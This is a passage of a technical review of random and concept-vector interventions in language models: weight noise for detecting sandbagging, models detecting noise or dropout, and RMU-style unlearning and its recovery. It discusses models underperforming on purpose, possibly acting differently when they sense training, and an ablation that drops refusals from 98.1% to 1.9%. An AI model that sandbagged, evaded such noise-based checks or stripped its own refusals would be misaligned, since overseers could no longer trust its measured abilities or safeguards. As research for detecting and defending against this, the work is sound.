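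The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018) but too small to be of much use. If both sets of ratios follow normal distributions with the published standard deviations (0.116 and 0.076), a randomly chosen underperforming case has a higher ratio than a randomly chosen normally performing one only about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. One model reached a ratio of 1.25 on two tasks, but noise often improved its performance even after it received its password. Taylor and colleagues had seen typical ratios of about 2 in models prompted to underperform.

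Training on a single correct demonstration from the same task restored the full performance of both models. It sometimes improved normal models too, so it was better at removing underperformance than at detecting it. Injecting noise needs no demonstration, but it takes many runs with different seeds and strengths, which requires a lot of compute for long tasks.

The evidence supports using weight noise as a low-effort first check for underperformance caused by a prompt. A large improvement is a good reason to investigate further. The lack of a large improvement is only weak evidence that the model is not underperforming, especially if a developer may have trained it to hide its abilities.

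### Meaningful directions for the same purpose

Tice and colleagues also cite preliminary work by Clymer, Juang and Field (2024), who perturbed activations to help identify models that were only pretending to share their developers' aims.

An alternative to adding noise is to steer toward honesty or away from deception. An exploratory experiment tried this in Llama-3.3-70B, using SAE directions with labels related to evaluation, deception, truthfulness and expertise. Some of them restored part of the accuracy that the model lost under a sandbagging prompt, and overall they did better than directions with unrelated labels. But a direction labelled as Japanese emoticons also worked, while some directions for accuracy and best performance did very little. The experiment did not include random vectors of the same length at the same layer, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from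 the labelled concepts and how much from disruption.

### Damage to ordinary abilities and safeguards

A model that is already doing its best has no underperformance for noise to disrupt. In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to use weight noise to lower Qwen3.5-4B's score by a chosen amount. As the noise increased, the model's accuracy on multiple-choice reasoning stayed between 88% and 90% and then suddenly collapsed, with no noise level giving a usable score in between.

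A trained change to the weights was much easier to control. Gan and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter on a weaker model's answers and adjusted its strength, which brought accuracy to within 1.9 points of the target on average. Hitting a target score took a direction learned from data, but even this did not faithfully imitate the weaker model. At high strengths, up to 97% of the new errors fell on a single answer letter.

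Noise might weaken refusal as well as sandbagging, since fixed random vectors sometimes stop a model from refusing. Noise that exposes a hidden ability could also make the model more likely to use it for harmful requests. We infer this from the fixed-vector experiments, because the weight-noise tests described above measured task performance, not refusal. An auditor should still test a noisy model's refusals separately before giving anyone access to it.

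### Whether models can report noise

A model that can tell when noise is being added could in principle behave differently during that time. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation LawZero tested whether eight models of 8 to 36 billion parameters could detect added noise. They added Gaussian noise to the outputs of the attention and MLP components at every layer, but only on the tokens of one sentence.

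The work follows experiments on whether models can report injected concepts. As Fornasiere and colleagues recount, Lindsey (2025) at Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.1 could sometimes identify the concept behind a steering vector. The interpretation is disputed because a vector for a concept also makes related words more likely, so a model might name the concept without detecting anything unusual. Gaussian noise avoids this problem because it does not favour any concept.

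In the first test, the models saw two sentences and had to say which one the researchers had perturbed. All eight models reached at least about 80% accuracy once the noise was strong enough, and most reached 100%. As a control, the researchers asked easy questions about the content, such as which sentence was about animals. The models still answered these correctly at noise levels where they could locate the noise, so they were not just choosing the noisy sentence regardless of the question.

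Stronger noise lowered accuracy on the easy questions too. The highest σ at which a model still answered 95% of them correctly ranged from 0.004 in Mistral-Small-24B to 0.27 in Seed-OSS-36B.

In the second test, the models saw a single sentence and had to say whether it had been perturbed. Without noise, none answered yes more than 12.6% of the time. At the strongest noise that left their comprehension largely intact, most answered yes at least 95.9% of the time. Olmo3.1-32B rarely answered yes, although it could locate the noise when it had two sentences to compare.

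The hardest test required a model to distinguish noise from dropout, a technique that some developers use during training. Dropout sets each number x to zero with probability p and divides the remaining numbers by 1 − p. Like Gaussian noise, it leaves the average of x unchanged. But its variance is x²p/(1 − p), so it disturbs large numbers more than small ones, while Gaussian noise disturbs them all equally. The two can therefore have different second-order effects even when the perturbations have the same length, and a model could use this difference to tell them apart.

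Only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B became more accurate at naming both perturbations, dropout and noise, as their strength increased. Qwen3-32B had a strong bias toward the word "dropout" and answered "noise" only 14.5% of the time under the strongest noise. When the choice was between "masking" and "jitter", it identified the noise correctly 86.7% of the time. Fifty pairs of unrelated labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", did not produce the same pattern. Most of the other models learned to tell the two perturbations apart from labelled examples in the prompt, but Llama-3.1-8B stayed near chance.

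Fornasiere and colleagues worry that a model could use dropout as a sign that it is in training, and behave differently once the dropout is gone. Noise-based tests for sandbagging have a similar weakness, because a model that recognised the noise could deliberately keep underperforming. It is less clear whether models can recognise weight noise, because it affects every token and leaves no undisturbed sentence for comparison.

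## Training activations toward a random vector

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) trains a model's weights so that, on text about a dangerous subject, a random vector replaces the model's usual activations. The vector stays fixed throughout training, and the model is also trained to keep its usual activations on other text. Adding noise to the weights changes them too, but without a target. RMU works well enough to have become a standard baseline for unlearning.

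### The first version aimed at a novice

RMU grew out of a method with a meaningful target. In March 2024, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, released the WMDP test together with a method they called Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT). They chose keywords such as "penetration testing" and gave the model two short prompts for each, one calling it a novice at the subject and one calling it an expert. The concept vector was the difference in activations:

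v = h(novice) − h(expert).

Training then moved the activations on dangerous text from h toward h + cv, with c = 50, to leave the model with a novice's knowledge. Li and colleagues argued that such a vector was "more precise than controlling towards a generic direction", and warned that a badly chosen direction could damage the model in unintended ways.

By May 2024 they had come to attribute the method's success to the larger norm of the activations on dangerous text, and thought the novice direction mattered little. They replaced that direction with a random vector and renamed the method RMU.

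RMU also dropped the original activation h from CUT's target, h + cv, leaving only the random vector. Comparing the two methods therefore doesn't isolate the effect of using a random vector instead of a meaningful one.

### The two-part loss

Let h be a token's activation in the original model, whose weights stay frozen, and h′ its activation in the model under training. RMU minimises

L = E_forget ‖h′ − cu‖² + α E_retain ‖h′ − h‖²,

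where u is a random vector of length 1, c sets the length of the target, and α sets the weight of the second term. The first average runs over the forget set, which consists of biology papers and passages about hacking from GitHub. The second runs over the retain set, which is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Training never uses the WMDP questions themselves.

The loss applies at a single layer, and training changes only that layer and the two before it, which saves memory. Li and colleagues tried layers from the third to the last. For Zephyr-7B, Dang, Pham and colleagues used layer 7 of 32, with c = 6.5 and α = 1,200 (*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, 2024). With this α, moving a retain-set activation adds 1,200 times as much to the loss as missing the target by the same squared distance on the forget set.

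If the first term reached zero, every token of dangerous text would have the same activation at layer 7. The later layers receive all their information through these activations, so they could not distinguish one dangerous question from another. Steering with a fixed vector does not erase these differences, because it adds the vector to the original activation.

### Results on WMDP and MMLU

The table compares the two versions' scores before and after unlearning. MT-Bench rates a model's conversation out of 10. The starting scores differ because Li and colleagues removed some questions between versions.

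| Model | Method | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | CUT | 65.5 → 29.3 | 42.9 → 24.9 | 58.5 → 57.0 | 7.33 → 7.20 |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | CUT | 76.3 → 30.9 | 45.8 → 29.2 | 72.9 → 69.0 | 7.65 → 7.11 |
| Yi-34B | RMU | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
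| Mixtral-8x7B | RMU | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

The random target did about as well as the novice target. It removed slightly less knowledge from Zephyr-7B and did less harm to Yi-34B's other abilities. Both targets worked much better than the three older unlearning methods that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr-7B. SCRUB, the best of the three on biology, lowered the biology score only to 43.8%, while MMLU fell to 51.2% and MT-Bench to 1.43.

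Overall MMLU accuracy dropped only slightly, but accuracy on some subjects fell more. CUT reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy on MMLU's virology questions from 52.4% to 22.9%, but barely changed its accuracy on college biology. Yi-34B's accuracy on computer security fell by 38 points. RMU likewise preserved general knowledge of biology and computer science but removed introductory knowledge close to the forget set.

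Subjects without a clear boundary were even harder to remove selectively. When Li and colleagues used CUT to remove law from Zephyr-7B, the score on law questions fell from 56.7% to 22.9%, but the score on jurisprudence, which they wanted to keep, also fell, from 71.3% to 32.4%. Removing physics lowered the mathematics score by only about a point.

Newer methods outperform RMU. For example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports a method with lower WMDP scores than RMU in Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B, and slightly higher MMLU scores.

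### How random the target is

RMU draws each entry of its vector uniformly from [0, 1), so the vector's direction is much less random than that of an isotropic vector. The cosine similarity between two draws, mentioned earlier, follows from this distribution and is about 0.75.

Let x and y be two such vectors before RMU scales them to length 1, each with d independent entries. An entry averages 1/2 and its square averages 1/3. The product of an entry of x and the matching entry of y averages 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. With thousands of entries, the sums lie close to their expected values, so

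x·y ≈ d/4 and ‖x‖² ≈ ‖y‖² ≈ d/3,

which gives

cos(x, y) ≈ (d/4)/(d/3) = 3/4.

The vector whose entries are all 1 has length √d, and its product with x is the sum of x's entries, about d/2. Its cosine with x is therefore about

(d/2)/(√(d/3) × √d) = √3/2 ≈ 0.87.

Scaling changes neither figure. At d = 4,096, the first varies between draws with a standard deviation of about 0.005, and the second with about half that. RMU's target direction is thus very nearly

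u ≈ 0.87e + 0.5r,

where e is the all-ones vector scaled to length 1 and r is a random direction at right angles to it. Three quarters of the squared length comes from e, which is the same in every run.

This weakens the claim that the direction is arbitrary. Ten runs of RMU with different seeds use ten vectors that are all about 41 degrees from one another, whereas ten isotropic vectors would be almost exactly at right angles. Success with all ten would show that a direction can work without being chosen for its meaning, but not that every direction works.

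The all-ones direction e has no known meaning, but some transformers, including GPT-2, remove an activation's component along it. Their normalisation begins by subtracting the average of the activation's entries, so later layers would receive only the 0.5r part of RMU's target. The models in the table above skip that subtraction, so their later layers receive the whole vector.

Other experiments suggest that the all-ones component isn't essential. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* includes a variant called Random Steering Vector (RSV), which draws its direction from a normal distribution and adds it to the original activation. The truthfulness vector in *Beyond forgetting* also worked well as a target. The direction probably matters little, but the original RMU experiments are weaker evidence for this than a reader would expect from the word "random".

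### Why the norm matters

Li and colleagues attribute the effect mostly to the raised norm. But because of normalisation, a larger norm matters mainly when it shrinks the share of the original content, as in the earlier calculation for large pushes.

Suppose the model lowers RMU's loss only by adding cu to every activation on dangerous text. For an activation h at right angles to u, the squared distance to the target falls from ‖h‖² + c² to ‖h‖². The table shows how much this lowers the loss for different values of c.

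| c relative to the norm of h | Share of the forget loss removed | Cosine with u afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.71 |
| 5 | 96% | 0.98 |

When c is large, the model can therefore remove almost all of the forget loss by adding cu, without erasing anything. The original content remains in the sum, but normalisation shrinks it to a fifth of its former size. When c is small, the model can remove most of the loss only by cancelling what the earlier layers wrote, which differs from token to token. Adding cu alone would do little harm in that case, because a push of 0.2 times the norm is well inside the flat region found in GPT-2.

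Dang and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. They computed the cosine similarity between u and the unlearned Zephyr-7B's activations on forget-set text. The similarities rose as they increased c, and most were close to 1 when c was large. A larger c lowered the WMDP score further, but it also caused a larger drop in the MMLU score.

They then kept c at 6.5 and varied the layer where they applied the target. RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 of Zephyr-7B and failed at layers 11 to 31. Activations in a transformer generally get longer with depth. In the early layers, activations on dangerous text started out shorter than 6.5 and grew toward that length during training, but in the later layers they were already longer than 6.5 and their length did not change.

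Dang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for using a larger c in later layers. They added a fixed noise vector to Zephyr-7B's activations at layer 7 and measured the relative change in the output of each later layer. The change shrank with depth, so they concluded that deeper layers need a stronger disturbance. Their derivation is harder to accept because it treats unlearning as finding the c that changes the later layers' output least, when the purpose of unlearning is to change that output. The comparison of norms explains the failure more directly.

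### Adaptive RMU

The remedy follows from the diagnosis. Adaptive RMU, which Dang and colleagues introduced, replaces the fixed c with a multiple of the original activation's norm, so the forget loss becomes

E_forget ‖h′ − β‖h‖u‖².

They tried values of β from 2 to 10 and reported results for β = 5, shown in the last row of the table above. A researcher still has to tune β, but no longer has to search for a separate c at every layer.

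At layer 7 of Zephyr-7B, Adaptive RMU lowered the biology score to 23.7% and the cybersecurity score to 26.5%, compared with 28.8% on both for RMU in the same experiments. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 55.0%, compared with 56.8% for RMU. The improvement in unlearning at this layer was small, since RMU's scores were already close to the 25% expected from guessing. The improvement was larger over layers 11 to 31, where biology scores averaged 15.6 points lower than with RMU and cybersecurity scores 9.6 points lower.

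The layer remained important in other models, as these selected results for Adaptive RMU show.

| Model | Layer | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | unmodified | 64.8 | 41.1 | 60.0 |
| | 7 | 26.1 | 25.5 | 56.5 |
| | 8 | 63.3 | 39.3 | 59.9 |
| | 9 | 26.2 | 25.6 | 56.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | unmodified | 71.2 | 43.9 | 62.0 |
| | 5 | 28.2 | 24.5 | 59.7 |
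| | 11 | 64.9 | 32.3 | 61.3 |
| | 21 | 33.7 | 28.6 | 60.8 |
| | 29 | 69.9 | 44.4 | 61.5 |
| Mistral-7B | unmodified | 67.3 | 44.1 | 58.7 |
| | 7 | 26.3 | 26.3 | 55.7 |
| | 11 | 27.6 | 25.7 | 35.1 |
| | 28 | 66.3 | 43.8 | 58.7 |

Scaling the target therefore fixes only part of the problem. The method mostly fails near the end of the network. Yi-6B forgot almost everything at layers 7 and 9 but almost nothing at layer 8, and a smooth relation between depth and norm can't explain that difference. Each layer had only one run, so some of this may be due to chance in training.

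The choice of retain set mattered even more. Dang and colleagues tried replacing Wikitext with WMDP's own retain sets, which contain harmless biology and computing text and ought to help a model keep related knowledge. With these sets, Adaptive RMU barely changed Zephyr-7B's biology score at most layers. At layers 6 and 10, it lowered the WMDP scores to near guessing but also lowered MMLU to about 30%. Li and colleagues had chosen Wikitext because they ran into the same difficulty.

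Dang and colleagues point to shared vocabulary. About 21% of the words in the biology retain set also occurred in the forget set, and the figure for cybersecurity was about 28%. The two terms of the loss therefore set conflicting targets for the activations of similar tokens. This suggests that the model learns to recognise a kind of text, largely from its words, and to move its activations toward the random vector when it does.

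### Lower confidence in every token

Dang and colleagues also asked what the later layers do with the random vector. They assume that training succeeds except for a small error, so that each forget-set token has the activation cu + ε, where the entries of ε are independent normal draws with variance η. Let g stand for all the later layers together and W for the final map to scores over possible next tokens. To first order, the scores are

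W g(cu + ε) ≈ W g(cu) + W J ε,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of g at cu. The first part is the same for every dangerous prompt. The second is random, with mean zero and a covariance proportional to η. The scores no longer depend on the question except through the error.

From this they predicted that the model would be less confident in the tokens it writes. To test this, they had Zephyr-7B write 30 tokens in response to each of 3,260 WMDP questions and recorded the highest token score at each step. After RMU, these scores were generally lower and varied much less, with a roughly normal distribution.

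The measurement supports the account, but low confidence doesn't follow from the derivation. The fixed part W g(cu) could strongly favour one token, and the model would repeat that token with high confidence. Adding the same amount to every score also leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a token's score alone doesn't determine its probability. The vector u is fixed once training begins, so the variance of the entries of cu describes differences between possible runs of RMU and is of little use for describing one finished model. This weakens the suggestion by Dang and colleagues that a larger c makes the scores more random by increasing that variance.

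The same analysis suggests why RMU resists automated searches for strings of text that make a model comply with a harmful request. When Li and colleagues ran such a search, it succeeded within 50 steps on the original Yi-34B, but the version unlearned with CUT still produced gibberish after 2,500. The search relies on the gradient of the output with respect to the prompt. If every dangerous prompt leads to nearly the same activation, that gradient is close to zero and cannot guide the search. The search can therefore fail even if the knowledge is still in the weights.

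### One junk direction

How far RMU should be trusted depends on whether it removes knowledge or hides it. The Center for AI Safety, which led the project, said in its announcement of *The WMDP Benchmark* that unlearning removes the knowledge altogether, unlike safeguards that only teach a model to suppress what it knows.

The activations of the unlearned Zephyr-7B give more mixed evidence. On dangerous prompts, they match the original model's until the layer that RMU targets, where they change abruptly and their norm jumps. Most of the difference lies along a single direction for biology and another for cybersecurity. If RMU drew both targets from [0, 1), these two directions should have a cosine of about 0.75. The model has learned to add the same large, meaningless vector to the residual stream whenever it detects a given subject, which is the shortcut expected from the loss calculation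 above.

With the junk component gone, the model wrote coherent answers again instead of gibberish. It also regained about 71% of the accuracy that RMU had removed on WMDP's biology questions, and about 45% on the cybersecurity questions. Based on Li and colleagues' figures, the scores would be about 54% and 35%, compared with 63.7% and 44.0% before unlearning.

A large part of RMU's effect is therefore interference with knowledge that the model still has. The rest is harder to interpret. The restored model was fluent but sometimes wrong, and denied at least one fact that the original model had stated correctly. One hypothesis is that, because RMU's code changes only the output weights of the MLPs, neurons that used to contribute facts on dangerous subjects may now write junk instead. Removing the junk would not bring back their old contribution. A preliminary test of this hypothesis was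 inconclusive. The estimated junk direction may also have been slightly off, which would leave some interference in place and make the model seem to have lost more knowledge than it did.

Li and colleagues trained probes at every layer of the unlearned models to pick the right WMDP answer, and the probes did only slightly better than guessing. This suggested that the knowledge had been removed, but a probe can only detect what the model has computed by that layer. If pushing activations toward a random vector stops the later layers from working out an answer, a probe can't find one, even if the weights still contain the necessary facts.

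Li and colleagues also found that further training on cybersecurity text restored Mistral-7B's score after CUT. They describe this text as the retain set in one place and as the forget set in another. If it was harmless computing text from the retain set, the recovery would suggest that the model had kept the knowledge all along, whereas the model could have learned it again from hacking material in the forget set. Either way, they do not recommend CUT for models whose weights anyone can download.

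### A stray word in a harmless question

If recognising a dangerous subject disrupts the model's activations, a single word from that subject might also disrupt them on a harmless question. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* tested this by replacing one of the wrong answers in ordinary MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the biology forget set. For most questions, this should make the task easier, if anything, because the new option is obviously irrelevant.

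The term reduced accuracy by 19.0% in the RMU model, 20.8% in the RSV model and 30.2% in the Adaptive RMU model, relative to the unmodified Zephyr-7B. A single token with a heavily disrupted activation can cause a wrong answer because attention carries the disruption to other tokens.

The same experiment also found reductions with six unlearning methods that have no target vector and instead train the model to disprefer the forget-set text, so random targets are not the only cause. These methods' reductions averaged 43.3%, and even the smallest, 27.8%, was larger than RMU's.

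*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* compares the problem to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker trains into a model to make it misbehave. RMU training has the same form, although nobody intends it to create a backdoor. Forget-set words act as the trigger, and the model learns to respond with the random vector. On this view, too, unlearning redirects knowledge rather than erasing it.

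A stronger target tends to make the model more fragile. With the layer fixed at 7, accuracy on the altered MMLU questions tended to fall as c or β increased. This is a problem for Adaptive RMU, which relies on longer targets to get its results in later layers. An early layer is the safer choice because it needs a shorter vector.

### Noise in the retain set as a remedy

The proposed repair uses randomness for the opposite purpose. Random Noise Augmentation (RNA) adds a fresh draw of Gaussian noise, δ, to the original model's activations on retain-set text. The retain term for RMU becomes

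α E_retain ‖h′ − (h + δ)‖².

The noise is meant to make the model less sensitive to small disturbances on ordinary text, including those that a stray word causes. Adding the noise requires no extra passes through the model and no knowledge of which words might cause problems.

RNA helped every method. It recovered 34.2% of the lost accuracy for RMU, 81.7% for Adaptive RMU and 83.2% for RSV. At these rates, a reduction of about 12% would remain for RMU, compared with 6% and 3% for the other two, so RMU would go from the least fragile of the three to the most fragile. Recovery averaged 51.7% for the six methods without a target vector. WMDP and ordinary MMLU scores stayed stable. On eight further tests of reasoning, truthfulness and similar abilities, RNA changed the scores of the three models with random targets by at most 1.4 points.

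Why it works is less clear. If the noise enters at the layer where the retain loss applies, its average effect on that loss is easy to compute. The noise has mean zero and is independent of h′, so

E‖h′ − (h + δ)‖² = ‖h′ − h‖² + dν,

where ν is the variance of each entry of δ. The extra term is a constant. On average, then, RNA doesn't change the direction in which training moves the weights. Any benefit has to come from the added randomness of individual training steps, which can keep a model from fitting its targets too precisely.

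The published theory takes a different route. It assumes that the finished model's own activations on retain-set text carry the noise, and derives the probability that the model rejects the effect of a forget-set word:

1/2 − (1/π) arctan[√(η/ν) / (1 + ρ)].

η is now the variance of the disturbance that the word causes, and ρ compares the model's sensitivity with and without the word. For η = ν and ρ = 1, the theorem gives a probability of about 35%. More noise raises this probability, but never above one half.

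The experiments also depart from the formula at high noise. As ν increased, accuracy on the altered questions rose and then declined, while the formula predicts that it should level off. Someone using RNA therefore has to tune the noise level by testing.

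## Replacing the random target with a meaningful one

RMU's results suggest that the target's direction matters little for forgetting, but they don't show what else changes when the target represents a concept. Dang and colleagues tested this in 2026 by changing only the vector in the training procedure. When training added the vector to the activations, a random vector usually caused as much forgetting as a concept vector. The concept vector also changed how the model behaved on ordinary prompts, sometimes drastically.

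### The two losses

Let h be an activation in the original model, h′ the same activation in the model under training, and v a vector of length 1. The addition version minimises

L = E_forget ‖h′ − (h + cv)‖² + α E_retain ‖h′ − h‖²,

and the ablation version minimises

L = E_forget ‖h′ − (h − c(h·v)v)‖² + α E_retain ‖h′ − h‖².

Both versions use RMU's forget and retain sets and train the MLPs' output matrices in layers 5 to 7. Unlike RMU, they keep h in the target. An activation here is the output of the MLP at layer 7, averaged over all tokens of a text, rather than the whole residual stream.

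For the truth vector, Dang and colleagues trained a probe on half of TruthfulQA, a set of questions meant to elicit common misconceptions from a model. The scores in the table are percentages. MC1 and MC2 are the multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA, with one correct answer and several correct answers respectively.

| Model | Target | WMDP | MMLU | MC1 | MC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | unmodified | 54.4 | 58.4 | 39.0 | 55.0 |
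| | add random | 25.6 | 55.9 | 38.4 | 55.9 |
| | add truth | 28.2 | 54.9 | 44.9 | 62.3 |
| | ablate random | 50.2 | 57.7 | 38.6 | 55.6 |
| | ablate truth | 32.9 | 52.0 | 26.1 | 40.0 |
| Mistral-7B | unmodified | 55.7 | 59.6 | 28.2 | 42.6 |
| | add random | 25.5 | 53.6 | 28.6 | 42.9 |
| | add truth | 25.0 | 53.0 | 34.1 | 49.9 |
| | ablate random | 51.1 | 58.7 | 28.4 | 43.2 |
| | ablate truth | 29.7 | 50.2 | 24.1 | 37.4 |

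With addition, both vectors brought WMDP accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing and lowered MMLU scores by similar amounts. Only the truth vector clearly raised the TruthfulQA scores. When the models wrote their own answers, it raised the average of four text-matching scores by 5.3 points for Zephyr and 12.7 for Mistral, compared with 2.0 and 0.8 for the random vector.

It is less certain how much of this gain comes from truthfulness. When Dang and colleagues trained the probe on 3% of the data, it classified only 56.3% of the validation examples correctly, yet adding its direction raised Zephyr's written-answer scores by 10.6 points on average. With 60% of the data, the probe classified 72.0% correctly, but the gain was only 0.7 points. The multiple-choice results were more consistent, with truth vectors from all five sample sizes raising both scores by 1.9 to 7.9 points.

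The truth vector can also replace the random one in RMU's loss, which discards h. Zephyr then scored 24.9% on WMDP, compared with 26.5% for RMU with a random vector. Unlike the earlier switch from CUT to RMU, this comparison changes only the target, and it supports the view that forgetting doesn't depend much on the direction. But the truth vector raised MC1 and MC2 by only 0.5 and 1.1 points in RMU, compared with 5.9 and 7.3 with addition. Perhaps a push toward truthfulness helps only if the model keeps the information it needs to answer.

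Steering with the truth vector at run time, without any training, also improved TruthfulQA scores, but it did not remove knowledge selectively. As the steering strength increased, WMDP and MMLU scores either stayed the same or fell together. The selectivity of the trained models therefore comes from training on the forget and retain sets, regardless of what the vector means.

Random addition did fail to remove knowledge from one model, Qwen2.5-7B, where it lowered the WMDP score only from 64.4% to 58.8%. Two vectors that represented ways of prompting a model to reason lowered it to 42.6% and 41.6%. But they also lowered the MMLU score by 9 and 13 points, compared with 3 for the random vector, so some of their effect on WMDP may be due to general damage to the model.

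### Why ablating a random direction usually fails

An activation typically has only about 1/64 of its norm along a random direction, so deleting that component removes almost nothing. The truth vector comes from a probe fitted to real activations, so an activation is more likely to have a larger component along it.

That would settle the matter if the experiments had used plain ablation, which corresponds to c = 1. For truthfulness in Zephyr, however, Dang and colleagues set c to 50. The target's component along v is then

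(1 − 50)(h·v) = −49(h·v).

The training objective is to reverse the component and make it 49 times as large. This is closer to adding a vector whose strength depends on h than to deleting one.

It may also explain why the random vector did much better in the sentiment experiments, where WMDP fell to 37.7%. Dang and colleagues chose a different c for each task. If the random runs used the same c as the concept runs, the typical size of a random push is c/64 times the activation's norm. The table shows this for Zephyr, with WMDP scores in per cent.

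| Task | c | Typical random push, relative to norm | WMDP, random | WMDP, concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 40 | 0.63 | 52.1 | 36.8 |
| Truthfulness | 50 | 0.78 | 50.2 | 32.9 |
| Language | 68 | 1.06 | 47.9 | 30.1 to 33.3 |
| Stereotypes | 90 | 1.41 | 43.8 | 29.8 |
| Sentiment | 120 | 1.88 | 37.7 | 35.4 |

The random vector's score falls steadily as c rises. The same happens on Mistral, where the score is 51.1% at c = 60, 47.6% at 90 and 44.2% at 110. The 37.7% therefore seems to result from a larger c rather than a lucky choice of direction. The concept scores don't follow this pattern, presumably because the size of the component differs between concepts.

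The result at layer 15 of Zephyr does not fit. There, c was 210, which should give a random push of about 3.3 times the norm, but the WMDP score fell only to 49.1%. The random vector may have been unusually close to perpendicular to the activations, but one run is not enough to confirm this.

Very large coefficients made random ablation destructive. At layer 30, with c = 3,200, WMDP fell to 25.7% and MMLU to 30.9%. In a separate experiment, Dang and colleagues used c = 450 to try to make a model forget the Harry Potter books. The random vector lowered the score for knowledge of the books from 46.4 to 2.6, but it also lowered the score for knowledge the model should have kept, from 67.7 to 2.1. The truth vector removed about as much knowledge of the books and left the other score at 60.6.

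The ablation loss is the same for v and −v, because the signs cancel in (h·v)v. Ablating the direction from negative to positive sentiment is therefore the same intervention as ablating the direction from positive to negative, although Dang and colleagues present the first as a way to make a model more negative and the second as a way to make it more positive.

The paper's numbers fit a simpler description, that Zephyr had become bad at telling negative film reviews from positive ones. After ablation, it correctly classified 44.2% of negative reviews and 66.6% of positive ones, down from 82.5% and 91.6%. Random ablation at about the same level of forgetting left the figures at 78.7% and 91.9%, so here the vector's meaning clearly mattered for the side effect and hardly at all for the forgetting.

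### Drawing a new target at every step

Random addition works only if the vector stays the same throughout training. Zephyr's WMDP score was 26.5% with a fixed vector and 53.1% with a vector redrawn at every step.

The loss explains why. Suppose u is a fresh random vector of length 1 whose average over draws is zero. The expected forget loss is then

E‖h′ − (h + cu)‖² = ‖h′ − h‖² − 2c(h′ − h)·E[u] + c² = ‖h′ − h‖² + c².

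The middle term vanishes because E[u] = 0. The remaining expression is smallest when h′ = h, so on average the forget loss penalizes changes to the activation, just as the retain loss does.

The measured activations are consistent with this. On WMDP text, their cosine with the original model's activations was 0.98 with redrawn vectors and 0.11 with a fixed one. If training reached its target and u was at right angles to h, a cosine of 0.11 means the push was about nine times as long as the original activation. That is far longer than the random pushes in the ablation experiments at layer 7, and long enough that the direction of the push hardly matters for forgetting.

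The argument depends on the random vectors averaging to zero. But RMU draws their entries from [0, 1), so the vectors share a large common component. Redrawing them at every step should still move activations toward that component, though Dang and colleagues did not test this.

Other losses can use fresh noise without this problem. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) proposed representation noising as a defence against harmful fine-tuning. It trains the model so that the distribution of its activations on harmful text resembles that of random noise. A model can't satisfy such a loss by moving every activation to the mean of the noise, because a single point doesn't have the spread of the noise.

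Circuit breakers, from Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), dispense with the target. On harmful text, they minimise

max(0, cos(h′, h)),

which reaches zero once the new activation is at right angles to the old one or points away from it. Zou and colleagues tested random targets as an alternative. The two approaches have more in common than their formulas suggest, since adding a random vector nine times as long as h already lowers the cosine to 0.11. The cosine loss just leaves the model free to choose where the activation goes, and removes the need to tune c.

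### What a concept target does to ordinary prompts

The clearest side effect came from using a refusal vector as the target. Llama-3-8B refused 3.8% of harmless instructions before unlearning, 4.8% after unlearning with a random target, and all of them after unlearning with the refusal vector. Zephyr's refusal rate rose from 8.6% to 9.6% with a random vector and to 37.5% with the refusal vector. These figures count any answer containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I do not" as a refusal, so they may be somewhat too high, but that could hardly explain Llama-3-8B's jump to 100%.

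Llama scored 62.5% on MMLU with the refusal target and 62.7% with the random one, and 31.8% and 34.0%, respectively, on WMDP. A developer who looked only at these two usual benchmarks would have judged the models equally good.

Training pushed activations toward refusal only on biology papers and text about hacking, but it also changed how Llama responded to harmless instructions. The retain set, Wikitext, contains no chat instructions, so it probably did little to protect the model's behaviour in conversation. Training toward a random target very likely also affects the model outside the targeted text, but the effect is harder to notice because a random direction seldom corresponds to a behaviour that anyone measures.

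Ablation can remove a safeguard. When Dang and colleagues ablated Llama's refusal direction, its refusal rate on harmful instructions fell from 98.1% to 1.9%. Ablating a random direction left the rate at 98.1%. Someone could present such a model as having lost its dangerous knowledge without mentioning that it had also lost its tendency to refuse.

Other concept vectors leaked in ways that a developer might want. With a vector for naming capitals, Zephyr answered 69.0% of prompts that gave only a country and the word "Label", up from 24.6%. The random vector lowered the figure to 11.2%. With a vector for Japanese, half of Zephyr's continuations of English texts contained unrequested Japanese, while none did with the random vector. In Qwen2.5-7B, a vector built from prompts with five worked examples raised accuracy on GSM8K math problems from 10.1% to 47.2% with no examples in the prompt.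 The unmodified model reached 81.8% when given the five examples.

Random targets also had side effects, some of them large. In one run, 93.2% of Mistral's answers about positive film reviews were invalid (neither "positive" nor "negative"), while the unmodified model gave no invalid answers. In a run with a slightly larger c, probably with another random draw, only 0.5% of its answers about negative reviews were invalid. On a test of stereotypes, a random vector lowered Mistral's share of stereotyped choices from 60.8% to 46.8%. This was more than half the effect of the vector meant to reduce stereotyping, which lowered the share to 36.6%. Random vectors also raised accuracy on an antonym task from 1.2% to 14.6% in Mistral and from 6.1% to 14.6% in Zephyr.

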